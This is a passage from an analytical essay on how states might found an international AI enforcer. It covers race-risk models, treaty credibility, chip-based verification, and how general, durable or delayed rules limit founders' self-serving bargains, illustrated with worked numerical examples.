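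Finus and Pintassilgo found that once they allowed such payments, learning could lead to larger and more effective treaties, and differences between countries became an advantage. In the published version, *The role of uncertainty and learning* (2013), they call the conditions under which the veil helps "rather the exception than the rule". Dellink and Finus, in *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (2012), were also much more positive about learning in a climate model with payments and very different world regions. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's game from three countries to any number. He found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning, and he traced the disagreement to a change in one of the assumptions.

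Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the countries that gain most can compensate the others. The founders of an AI enforcer could do this in many of their disputes. For example, a state that benefits from a generous exemption could give the others money, chips or votes. It is harder to see what would compensate a state that expects to lose its independence, especially if the compensation is due after the other side has become strong enough to withhold it. Compensation seems a poor substitute for early agreement about who ends up in charge.

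Uncertainty can also prevent agreement. Finus and Pintassilgo describe a 1991 paper in which Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed that voters may reject a trade reform that would benefit them overall because they cannot tell in advance who will gain. Suppose five states vote by simple majority on whether to found an enforcer. Two know they would gain 10 each. Among the other three, one would gain 10 and two would lose 8 each, but nobody knows which. Each of the three expects to lose 2 on average, so the proposal fails by three votes to two. If the three had known their positions, it would have passed by three votes to two, and the total gain would have been 14.

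The problem in this example is that two states know where they stand and three don't. A founding conference with two AI powers and many other countries might resemble this example more than a model in which every country is equally uncertain.

Politicians can also use uncertainty about the problem itself as a reason to do nothing. In March 2001, President George W. Bush wrote to senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, citing "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". He also said that action could harm consumers, so he was apparently fairly sure who would bear the costs.

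### What rivals know during a race

If founders fail to agree, they race, so the more dangerous the race would be, the more they gain by agreeing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that danger depends on what the competitors know. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.9 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

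Armstrong and colleagues derived formulas for three cases: no team knows any team's ability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows every team's ability. For two teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the formulas give these risks.

| Maximum ability (µ) | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
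| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When µ is 2 and no team knows how strong it or its rivals are, a team that cuts its safety from 100% to 99% raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. Because it would win about half the time anyway, the cut also raises its chance of causing a disaster by half a point. These effects cancel, so the team gains nothing. A team has more to gain from cutting safety if it knows it is weak or can see a rival close behind.

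Secrecy is not always safer. Suppose that µ is 1 and the teams dislike a rival's victory only half as much as a disaster. The risk is then 56% if each team knows only its own ability, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. There is no risk if neither team knows even its own ability, but real laboratories and governments know a good deal about themselves.

This change in attitudes also makes the race safer in all three cases. When µ is 1, the risk falls from 50% to zero, from 67% to 56%, or from 67% to 42%, depending on what the teams know. A promise to share the winnings could have a similar effect, since each side would have less to fear from the other's success. Roussel and colleagues also found that a pause can be stable under more conditions when winning brings a smaller advantage. The 20% guarantee might therefore reduce the risk even if the race went on, provided both sides believed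 it.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a case in which less information makes things worse. When competing firms face a high risk of disaster, each wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they can't reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and hopes the others will give up first.

The two models give different results because they concern different kinds of information. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are uncertain about ability, and in *Racing to Ruin* firms are uncertain about conduct. Founders would ideally know very little about who is likely to win and a great deal about who is obeying the limits. But an inspector who counts a country's chips to check compliance also learns how strong the country is. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each founder has complied,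 but the founders would then have to trust it much more.

Uncertainty about who is stronger does not always calm rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could create uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken, and that both could be severely destabilising. A state that thinks it could lose everything might sign a deal that insures it against that loss, but it might also attack its rival before the rival gets stronger. The veil makes signing more attractive only if a credible deal is on offer.

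### Why the winner would keep its word

The most serious objection to agreeing early is that the winner can break the deal as soon as it knows it has won. In the square-root example, a winner that keeps its promise and takes 80% gets a utility of 0.89, while one that breaks it and takes everything gets 1. The promise was valuable insurance before the race, but afterwards the winner no longer needs the insurance and still has to give up 20% to the others.

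Ordinary insurance works because a court can make people pay. States that break treaties today can face sanctions, lost trade and hostile alliances, but the winner of this race might be too strong for these to deter it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", which would leave no equal or higher power to enforce an agreement against it.

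An unreliable promise does no harm if both sides are equally likely to break it, since they can keep racing in the meantime. But it can harm a side that is more likely to keep it. Suppose that in an even race one government would honour the 80% deal and the other would not. The honest government will share if it wins and get nothing if it loses, so it expects 0.45 with the deal and 0.5 without it, and should refuse to sign.

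These doubts matter more when a founder has to give something up immediately. Suppose a leader with a 70% chance of winning is offered 60% of the prize under a treaty, but must first give up its head start. If the treaty holds, that share is worth √0.6, or about 0.77, to the leader. If it fails, the race restarts with even odds, which are worth 0.5. Refusing the treaty is worth 0.7, so the leader should sign only if it thinks the treaty has at least a 73% chance of holding.

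MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that credible commitments are very challenging here, and suggest that AI itself could help with them. It might do so, for instance, by monitoring compliance without revealing secrets. But the AI that makes a promise enforceable could arrive at about the same time as the AI that decides the race, which would be too late to help.

### Exit terms

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a mild example of this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 to limit defences against each other's missiles. It had no end date, but a party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. As Finke recounts, President George W. Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states and the changes since the collapse of the Soviet Union. The United States had not won in the sense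 that matters here, because Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons. But the two countries were equals when they signed the treaty, and the United States withdrew about a decade after that stopped being true.

A treaty on AI could at least deny a state that builds superintelligence a legal excuse for leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes leave a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally, but generally only if the parties did not foresee the change. If the treaty sets out what happens when one of its founders builds superintelligence, the founders have foreseen that change. Including such a provision would be worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, though a state strong enough to ignore its rivals could also ignore the Convention.

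Finke recommends a fixed period of five years, with a possible extension of two more. He assumes that signatories cannot shut down each other's chips, so they would keep to the agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain.

These terms suit a temporary limit on training, but they could not secure a share of power for the loser. The founders would have to renew the agreement after five years, when they might know much better who was ahead. A state that had taken a clear lead could then let the agreement expire without breaking any promise.

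### Building the enforcement first

If the winner won't enforce the deal against itself, something else must be able to do so by the time the winner emerges. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes one way to do this. Each AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant security processor that can report what the chip is computing or block forbidden uses. In one version, chips would accept new rules only if all the major states had signed them electronically. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months unless a majority of those states extended it, so no single state could stall the whole system by refusing to sign.

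A government could then announce that it was leaving the agreement, but its chips would still operate under the old rules. To escape those rules, it would have to break the protection or make new chips without it, and either would probably give the others time to respond.

One state might secretly find a way around the protection. It could then free its own chips and refuse to sign any change that would release everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on verification may be more stable. The chips would report violations without preventing them, so a state that caught its rival cheating could immediately start racing again, and the rival would gain little.

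Aarne and Petrie estimate how large the advantage from cheating would have to be. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, winning at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state should break the agreement only if cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. They think quick detection could keep a cheater's chance of winning below that threshold.

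As with the 20% argument, the result depends heavily on how much more a state values winning than sharing. If value is proportional to power, winning is worth twice as much as sharing between two equal partners, and the limit falls from 74% to 56%. If value grows with the square root of power, winning is worth about 1.4 times as much as sharing, which is close to the paper's figure.

By the same calculation, once a state is certain that it would win, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, compared with 1 for cooperating. It would keep the agreement only if it saw more than a one-in-three risk of catastrophe. A state that already controlled a superintelligence would presumably see much less risk than that, so verification alone would not keep it in the agreement. Verification therefore has to catch cheating while the outcome is still uncertain.

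Aarne and Petrie also distinguish two kinds of promise. A leading state can promise not to threaten the others' sovereignty, however far ahead it gets, or the states can agree that nobody will get far ahead. Leaders would much prefer the first, but the second is safer for followers, because a state that relies on the first may be hopelessly behind by the time somebody invents a weapon the promise did not cover. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to press for the second early, while they still have military and economic strength to bargain with.

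An enforcer that limits AI development relies on the second kind of promise. A possible winner agrees to stop before it has won, when the others can still punish it, so the agreement depends much less on the winner's good faith than the 20% deal does. Some of the problem would remain, because a founder whose military project was exempt, or a group of officials who controlled the enforcer's own computers, might still pull ahead of everyone else.

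The founders would also need to start well before they expected anyone to win. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips straight away if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart thought one kind of security processor could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. But they listed other work that had to start early, including tracking chips from the factory onwards and building data centres that rival states could both trust.

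This delay makes it easy for a founder to sign a fair agreement today, take its time over the equipment, and wait until it has a better idea of who is winning before deciding whether to finish. Its rivals could learn more about its intentions from how much it spends on verification, and how soon it lets inspectors into its data centres, than from its signature.

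## Rules that name no party

Founders who agree early still have to choose the wording of their agreement, and each will look for words that favour it. Generality makes this harder. If a rule must apply to everyone alike and name no party, its authors have to live under it too, so they cannot easily aim it at a rival. (It also leaves them less certain how the rule will affect them, as with Brennan and Buchanan's dairy farmer.)

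### One rule for everybody

Buchanan made his fullest case for generality with the economist Roger Congleton in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998). They start by observing that everyone would prefer rules that restrain other people but not themselves. Since nobody else would accept such rules, people agree to restraints on themselves in exchange for restraints on others, and the resulting rules tend to be general. Buchanan and Congleton concede that people who can clearly see their relative positions may value the rules so differently that they can't agree.

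Most people expect a judge to apply the same law to every defendant, yet they put up with budgets that reward particular groups. Buchanan and Congleton wanted to hold everyday politics to the same standard as the courts. In their chapter *Generality and the political agenda*, they call the relationship between generality and majority rule "unnatural". A majority can usually do better by favouring its own members, so the constitution has to prevent this.

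Suppose three states govern an enforcer by majority vote. Closing one state's largest data centre would benefit each of the other two by 10 and harm the owner by 40. Any two states can therefore gain by outvoting the third, even if the data centre is perfectly safe. Now suppose the enforcer can close data centres only by setting a size limit for all states, and each state owns one data centre above it. Each state would gain 20 from its two rivals' losses and lose 40 itself, so it will vote for the limit only if it thinks the added safety is worth more than 20. Because the states can no longer single out a rival, their votes depend on how dangerous they think large data centres are.

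This protection disappears if only one of the three owns a data centre above the chosen size. The other two can then pass a limit that hurts only that owner, without naming it.

Niclas Berggren (The Independent Review, 2014) gives three reasons to prefer general rules. They satisfy people who think it unfair to use politics to gain favours, they leave lobbyists with less to gain, and they push officials to spend money where it does the most good. The effect on lobbying probably matters most for an enforcer, because privileges granted at its founding last a long time.

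Berggren also describes how Buchanan and Congleton would apply the principle to taxes. The state would tax all income at one rate, with no exemptions, and any redistribution would be an equal payment to every citizen. Suppose three citizens have incomes of 20, 40 and 120. A 30% tax raises 54, enough to pay each of them 18, so the first gains 12, the second gains 6 and the third loses 18. Nobody can lobby for a special exemption under this general rule, but people will still fight over the rate, because they can all predict how a higher one would affect them, and the first two can outvote the third.

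### Wording that others will interpret

Buchanan proposed in 2005 that the US Constitution should forbid discriminatory politics. He quoted a version by Friedrich Hayek: "Congress shall make no law authorizing government to take any discriminatory measures of coercion." Young (2023), in *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, largely shares Buchanan's aim but thinks such a clause could fail or even backfire, because somebody has to interpret it.

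Young's main example is the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1824 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a state-granted monopoly on navigation, which helped put traders on an equal footing. By the 1940s the Court read "commerce" to cover almost any economic activity, and Congress could use the same clause to favour particular industries. Young argues that people who stand to gain from a new meaning will keep pushing for it, and that a partisan reading is hard to reverse once the courts accept it. He admits that interpretation can also move away from partisanship. The First Amendment gave political speech little protection until well into the twentieth century, though its text was the same.

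Two legal scholars had raised similar doubts in replies to Buchanan. Akhil Amar asked what the amendment would add to the existing guarantee of equal protection, and whether it would forbid a tax allowance for people below the poverty line. Alex Kozinski, a federal judge, pointed out that all government action discriminates, since even a uniform tax falls more heavily on some people than on others. He thought the amendment would more or less put the courts in charge of the federal government. An enforcer with such a clause would have the same problem, because whoever heard complaints of unequal treatment could overturn almost any of its decisions.

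An AI treaty would be at least as hard to word precisely. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it should not cover spellcheckers. But a narrow definition might encourage developers to invent a new kind of system that falls outside it.

Young suggests that constitution-makers rely more on procedures, such as how to fill offices and who can block whom, and less on broad promises. He is right that procedures are clearer. A clause that gives each state two senators leaves little room for reinterpretation, but this also means that nobody can interpret away the small states' advantage. Precise wording makes it harder for later officials to bend a rule towards their friends, but it also lets founders work out in advance whom the rule will favour.

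### The date that selected five countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no country, but only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met it. Since the date had already passed when states began to sign, no other country could ever qualify.

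The drafters could have changed the number of winners by moving the cut-off date. Two countries would have qualified with a cut-off at the start of 1950, three with one at the start of 1955, and four with one at the start of 1961. The same five would have qualified with any date between China's first test in October 1964 and India's in May 1974.

The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspections of their nuclear material, which the treaty does not require of the five. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and each can block any amendment. Under the treaty's definition, Britain would still be a nuclear-weapon state if it scrapped all its warheads, while India is not one despite having had nuclear weapons for decades. India has never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory.

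There is still a good case for the treaty. The five nuclear states would not have given up their weapons in 1968, and each additional nuclear power would have made a nuclear war more likely. The treaty now has 191 parties, and according to Scher and colleagues it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. So a partisan rule can still be worth having. The neutral wording may have made the treaty less humiliating to sign, but it did not extend the right to keep nuclear weapons to any other state.

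The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency has a more open rule, which reserves ten seats on the agency's board for the members most advanced in atomic technology. The outgoing board chooses these members each year, and it regularly chooses India, which the treaty's cutoff date excluded. A country can qualify for a seat by developing its nuclear industry, although "most advanced" is loose enough to give the outgoing board some room to favour friendly countries. Scher and colleagues modelled their Executive Council on this board, but they specified its first two members by name.

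### A ceiling on training

The same plan would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, whoever carries them out. Scher and colleagues point out that treaties often use numerical limits because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests. Numerical limits deal with much of Young's worry about interpretation, but they can easily be set to constrain a particular state. If one state is planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and its rival can reach only 8 × 10^25, a ceiling of 10^26 would stop only the first state's run.

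At 10^24, the ceiling would favour developers that had already trained larger models, though it would also stop them from pulling further ahead. Between 50 and 100 such models existed in mid-2025, most of them from American and Chinese companies.

Their advantage could fade as training methods improve. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a newcomer training at the ceiling could, after about a year and a half, match a model trained with five times as much computation. Matching one trained with a hundred times as much would take just over four years. But the plan's restrictions on research, though meant for safety, would slow that improvement and make today's ranking last longer.

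A more neutral version might read: "No member may train a model with more computation than the largest model that has passed the agreed safety tests. The limit shall fall each year in proportion to measured improvements in training methods." Followers could then reach the level of the leaders, but nobody could go beyond it. This would allow more large training runs in more places, which Scher and colleagues would probably consider reckless. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

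### An exemption for systems that already exist

The plan exempts the use of existing models, but anyone who trained one further could use at most 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Scher and colleagues include this exemption because developers have openly released many of these models, and nobody could recall all the copies.

Almost everyone benefits when an openly released model is exempt. But if a company keeps its model on its own servers, the exemption works like a licence that no competitor can obtain. As with the 1967 test date, no state or company can join the favoured group after signing. The model might eventually become outdated, but the limits on research would delay that too.

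The choice of date creates a further problem. If the founders announce a future date, developers will hurry to train the largest models they can before it arrives, which is what the agreement is supposed to prevent. A past date avoids the rush, but then everybody knows which models qualify. A past date still seems better because the rush could be dangerous, so the founders would have to reduce the privilege in some other way.

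The rule could read, "Members may use any existing model that passes the agreed safety tests, and whoever controls such a model shall offer its use to all members on the same terms." This would still reward the owner, who could charge for access, but other members could use the model too. It would work less well for military models, since no government is likely to rent those to its rivals.

### Votes in proportion to computing power

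Suppose each member's votes are proportional to its installed AI computing power. One state has 60%, another has 20% and eight others have 2.5% each. These shares are invented, but the United States would currently gain the most from such a rule. If decisions need a simple majority, the first state can make all of them alone. If they need 85% of the votes, either of the two large states can block a decision alone, while seven of the eight small ones would have to act together to block one.

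Any state can try to change this by installing more chips, but the enforcer would have a say in who gets them. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, for instance, nobody could sell a member the machinery for making AI chips unless the whole Executive Council agreed. If members voted on such sales in proportion to their computing power, the state with 60% could stop the others from ever gaining votes. This voting rule would also reward members for accumulating the computing power that the enforcer is meant to control.

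Giving every member one vote favours states with few chips, even though the rule looks neutral, because those states would lose little under strict limits. In the example, the eight small states could close the large states' data centres whenever they liked. A possible compromise is to require the consent of each main interest for major decisions, as the nineteenth-century American politician John C. Calhoun proposed for his country. *Calhoun’s concurrent majority as a generality norm* presents this as a practical way to apply Buchanan and Congleton's principle. But Calhoun wanted to protect the slave states from a national majority, so his rule can also protect interests that don't deserve it.

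The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a milder version. Its members can tighten controls by a two-thirds vote, if the two-thirds includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An enforcer could similarly require one majority among members with a lot of computing power and another among members with little, and re-sort the members each year. If only the two states with the most computing power were above the dividing line, a majority of that group would mean both of them, and each would have a veto. The founders would need to draw the line low enough to put perhaps a dozen states above it.

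### When unequal treatment is justified

An enforcer that treated every member identically would waste much of its effort. Suppose it has 50 members, only five of which own enough chips for a dangerous training run. Its yearly budget is 100, and a thorough inspection of one country costs 10. If the enforcer spends 2 on each member, 90 goes to countries that could not carry out such a run, and each of the other five gets a fifth of a thorough inspection. Inspecting those five thoroughly would cost 50 and leave 50 for spot checks elsewhere.

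In *Democracy as a Game of Trust*, Oprea makes a related objection to Buchanan and Congleton. In her model of a two-party democracy, requiring generality sometimes leads to less efficient results than unconstrained majority rule, and she warns that it can also give citizens less reason to take part in politics. Berggren treats generality as a default that other arguments can sometimes override, but every founder will claim to have such an argument.

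Two tests can help to separate justified differences in treatment from privileges. A member should be able to enter or leave the favoured group by changing what it does after signing, and the difference should still help to prevent dangerous AI if the members swapped places. A rule that fails either test probably grants a privilege.

Inspecting states with more computing power more heavily passes on both questions. The number of inspectors rises and falls with the number of chips a state has, and the reason for inspecting is the same whoever owns them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar rule, which lets countries with very little nuclear material postpone most inspections until they acquire more. The 1967 test date fails on the first question. Votes in proportion to computing power pass on the first question, at least formally, but fail on the second, because giving the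 most votes to whoever has the most chips does not make the chips any safer.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written approval before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, anywhere in the coalition. No other state could earn this role and neither of the two could lose it, so the rule fails on the first question. A general version could require approval from inspectors of any two members other than the host. This case is harder, though, because Washington and Beijing might refuse to rely on anyone else's inspectors, and the other founders might then decide that the privilege was worth granting to get both countries to sign.

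Founders could still abuse these questions by disguising a privilege as a safety measure. For instance, a leading state might say that its laboratories need less inspection because they are more careful. This could well be true. The others could then propose lighter inspection for every laboratory with an equally good safety record, including those of the leader's main rival, and see whether the leader still supports the idea.

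## Long-lasting rules and delayed effect

A rule that names no party can still favour whoever leads when the founders sign. Suppose a rule lets the member with the most computing power appoint the enforcer's inspectors. Any member could hold that position one day, but only one holds it now. Brennan and Buchanan expected durability to help with this problem, because no member can count on leading for as long as a lasting rule stays in force. Whether it helps depends on how soon the leader expects to lose its place and how much it cares about the years after that.

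### A rule that pays whoever leads

Take two founders, a leader and a follower. Each year, the biased rule about inspectors gives whoever leads a gain of b and costs the other c, while a neutral rule gives both of them 0. The leader keeps its place from one year to the next with probability q, and otherwise the two swap. Assume that c is greater than b, so the biased rule wastes something overall. (If it wasted nothing, a leader that doesn't mind risk would never have a reason to give it up.)

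Let λ = 2q − 1, so that λ is 1 if the ranking never changes and 0 if a coin toss decides it every year. Today's leader will be leading in t years with probability (1 + λ^t)/2, so its expected payoff in that year is ½[(b + c)λ^t − (c − b)]. The λ^t term is the leader's initial advantage, which shrinks over time, while the other term is the average loss from a wasteful rule, which stays constant.

Founders usually care less about later years. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 next year. Weighting each year by δ^t and adding them all up, the biased rule is worth this much to today's leader:

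½[(b + c)/(1 − δλ) − (c − b)/(1 − δ)]

The leader prefers the neutral rule if this is negative, which means that

(1 − δλ)/(1 − δ) > (c + b)/(c − b).

With invented payoffs of b = 1 and c = 1.5, the right-hand side is 5. A leader with δ = 0.9 then prefers the neutral rule if q is below about 0.78. A more patient leader, with δ = 0.99, prefers it if q is below about 0.98.

At q = 0.9, for example, the leader expects to gain 1 in the first year, 0.75 in the second and 0.55 in the third. From the ninth year on it expects a loss, because its chance of still leading has fallen below 60%. The yearly loss never exceeds 0.25, but it continues as long as the rule does. The early gains outweigh the later losses at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.99. Brennan and Buchanan's claim therefore holds in this model only for founders who are patient enough or insecure enough.

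### Founders in a hurry

In this example, a leader whose δ is below 0.8 prefers the biased rule however long the rule will last, even if a coin toss will pick the leader every year from the second onwards. Many politicians are probably that impatient. A minister might value next year at 0.9 if she were sure of staying in office, but have a one-in-four chance of losing office each year and not care who appoints the inspectors after she has gone. Her δ would then be 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68.

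Brennan and Buchanan argued that people rationally discount the future more heavily when they choose collectively than when they choose for themselves. A government has less reason to save money, for instance, if it can't stop its successor from spending it. They offered this as a reason for having constitutional rules, but founders also choose collectively, so the same impatience could affect which rules they pick.

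Several rules in the US Constitution leave officials unsure whom their decisions will benefit. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) sorts these rules by method. Some require laws to apply only to future conduct, some require laws to be general, some make decisions last, and some delay when decisions take effect. Vermeule also lists random selection, which the Constitution hardly uses. He writes about officials who work under a constitution, whereas Buchanan and Tullock wrote about the people who draft one, but drafters can use the same methods on themselves.

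Making a rule general does little to keep legislators uncertain about whom it will affect if the rule covers past conduct. Vermeule gives the example of a statute that would put to death everyone who has previously stolen. It applies to all thieves alike, but legislators can safely vote for it if they know that neither they nor their friends have stolen anything. The nuclear treaty's 1967 test date had much the same defect.

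Vermeule has serious doubts about durability. One is about discounting. Another is that people often know a fair amount about a rule's effects over the next few years but very little about its later effects, so they may sensibly ignore what they can't predict. The leader in the model at least knows q, but a real leader might decide that nobody can say anything useful about AI in 2050 and take the gains it can foresee.

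Loose interpretation makes this worse. Republicans who impeached President Clinton could have read the grounds for impeachment narrowly to protect a future Republican president. But they might have reasoned that restraint would gain them nothing, because Democrats would find a way around the precedent anyway. A leading state asked to accept tight limits on its own exemptions could reason the same way about the next leading state.

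Other delegates at Philadelphia besides Roger Sherman talked about descendants to get their colleagues to think further ahead. George Mason argued that even selfish men should protect every class, because however rich the delegates were, their descendants would eventually be spread through the lowest classes. Gouverneur Morris asked who could say which state he or his children would live in the next year. According to Vermeule, such arguments largely failed to overcome short-term interests, and the large and small states settled the main questions partly by frank bargaining.

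The appeal to descendants would probably help even less in founding an enforcer. Mason relied on families moving between classes, and Morris on people moving between states. An American official's grandchildren may well be poor, but they will most likely still be American, so caring about them raises her δ without lowering q.

### Rules that keep the leader in front

The analysis so far assumes that the biased rule doesn't affect who leads. In practice, control of the inspectors would help a leader stay ahead by giving it access to rivals' facilities. This entrenchment changes the calculation, because the leader should use the q, or probability of keeping its lead, that it expects under the biased rule. Suppose a leader with δ = 0.9 would keep its place with probability 0.7 under a neutral rule and 0.8 under the biased one. It would reject the biased rule if q stayed at 0.7, but it prefers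 the rule because 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.78.

If the rule fixes the ranking for good, q and λ are both 1. The left-hand side of the condition is then 1 for any δ, and the right-hand side is always more than 1, so the condition fails however patient the leader is. Greater patience even raises the biased rule's value to today's leader, as this table shows.

| Discount factor δ | Leader stays with q = 0.7 | Leader stays with q = 0.9 | Ranking never changes |
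|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | −22.9 | −19.0 | 100 |

A privilege for a named state belongs in the last column too, because the state keeps it whether or not it still leads.

In ordinary politics, interest groups already give more for laws that will last. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, treat a law that favours an industry as something the legislature sells for votes, campaign money or future favours. The industry will offer little if the next legislature can cancel the deal. Slow procedures make repeal harder, and judges who don't depend on the current legislature can enforce the bargain as its makers understood it. With interest at 10% and a 20% chance in each period that judges nullify the privilege, Landes and Posner calculate that a lasting privilege is worth almost three times as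 much as one that covers a single period. The chance of nullification would have to be nearly one in two before the lasting privilege was worth no more than the single-period one.

Landes and Posner regard a constitutional right as a more durable version of the same thing, available to groups strong enough to get it. The economists Mark Crain and Robert Tollison took up this point in a 1979 article on constitutional change. A later article, *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, calls Landes and Posner's theory of the courts "seriously deficient" because it ignores how hard it is for legislators, or judges, to act together to keep courts independent. That objection concerns why independent courts exist and doesn't dispute the value of durability.

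Boudreaux and Pritchard (1993), in *Rewriting the Constitution*, ask when a group would go to the extra expense of seeking a constitutional amendment instead of an ordinary law. A group that expects no serious opposition needs only a law. A group that already faces strong opposition will probably fail to get an amendment. An amendment is most attractive to a group whose opponents are weak now but likely to be strong later, or to one that will struggle to stay organised.

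A state that leads in AI and expects others to catch up is in the first of these situations. Instead of becoming impartial, it can ask for a permanent seat while the others still need its signature. Uncertainty about its future position then makes it want a privilege reserved for it by name. Founders could rule this out by insisting on general wording, so durability seems to depend on generality more than the reverse.

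American state constitutions contain many privileges of this kind. Anderson (1994), in *The Constitution of Liberty to Tax and Spend*, found clauses that set maximum railroad rates, capped interest on loans, exempted disabled veterans from property tax, and paid for a fund that bought land and sold it to veterans at a discount. Some of these may have been good policies. The clauses are imperfect evidence about durability, because most state constitutions are much easier to amend than the federal one. *Malleable Constitutions* argues that easy amendment helps a constitution keep up with social change but also draws in everyday fights between interest groups. The privileges may therefore be numerous as much because they were easy to add as because they last.

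Making a charter hard to amend also protects some clauses better than others. The supporters of Prohibition got a constitutional amendment, but enforcing it took a lot of money every year, and later Congresses would not provide enough. Landes and Posner conclude that this effectively nullified the amendment, which was repealed after 13 years. An enforcer's limits on training would have the same weakness, since somebody has to pay the inspectors every year, while keeping a permanent seat or a veto costs almost nothing. Under a charter meant to last a century, the limits on training could therefore go unenforced while the permanent seats and vetoes remained.

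### Haggling over terms that will last

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that a long future makes an international agreement easier to enforce, because a state that cheats may lose many years of cooperation. But it also gives states a reason to bargain harder and hold out longer, because the terms will bind them for a long time.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two founders both want an enforcer but disagree about the voting rule. Until one gives in, both get nothing. After that, the one who gave in gets 4 a year and the other gets 6. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent extra 2 a year is worth 20 today, but a founder who holds out forgoes the 4 a year it could get by giving in. Holding out is therefore just worthwhile if the rival has a 20% chance of giving in each year, since 20% of 20 is 4. If both give in at that rate, the standoff lasts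 two and a half years on average.

At an interest rate of 1%, the extra 2 a year is worth 200. Each founder will now hold out even if the rival has only a 2% yearly chance of giving in, and the average standoff lasts 25 years. (If everybody knows that one side is more stubborn, the other may give in at once.)

An interest rate of 1% corresponds to a δ of about 0.99. So the patience that would persuade a leader to accept a neutral rule could also keep the founders from agreeing on anything. Fear of AI would lead them to agree sooner. If both sides also lost 12 for each year without an enforcer, they would lose 16 a year by holding out, and at 10% interest the standoff would last about seven and a half months. The founders could also shorten the standoff by choosing between rules that differ less in whom they favour.

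### Starting later

When a rule is long-lasting, a founder has to consider how it will fare under the rule in distant years as well as in the near ones, when it knows its position. Delaying the rule's effect removes the near years from that calculation. Vermeule points out that a delay creates no new uncertainty, but confines the decision to the period people were already uncertain about.

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. A member who may lose her seat can't tell whether she is voting a raise for herself or for a rival. The Emoluments Clause bars members of Congress from federal offices that were created, or whose pay went up, during their current term. A member can still hope for such a job later, but by then she or the president who promised it may be out of office.

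If the biased rule starts after d years, the leader's head start has already shrunk to λ^d of its original size. The condition for preferring the neutral rule becomes

(1 − δλ)/(1 − δ) > λ^d (c + b)/(c − b).

For a leader with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.9, the left-hand side is 2.8, and a delay of three years is enough.

| Delay in years | Right-hand side | Worth of the biased rule to today's leader |
|---|---|---|
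| 0 | 5.00 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2.56 | −0.16 |

A delay can persuade even the impatient minister, who would not be persuaded by making the rules last longer. If her country leads and its q is 0.9, she prefers the neutral rule once the delay reaches six years, because by then she can expect few years of benefit from the biased rule. But she also has little reason to care which rule is chosen, so she might trade her vote for something she wants now.

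Delay can also deal with entrenchment, as long as positions can still change before the rule takes effect. Suppose the ranking shifts with q = 0.9 until the biased rule begins, and then never changes. After an eight-year delay, today's leader has only a 58% chance of being locked in at the top. It would lose more from being locked in at the bottom than it would gain at the top, so it prefers the neutral rule.

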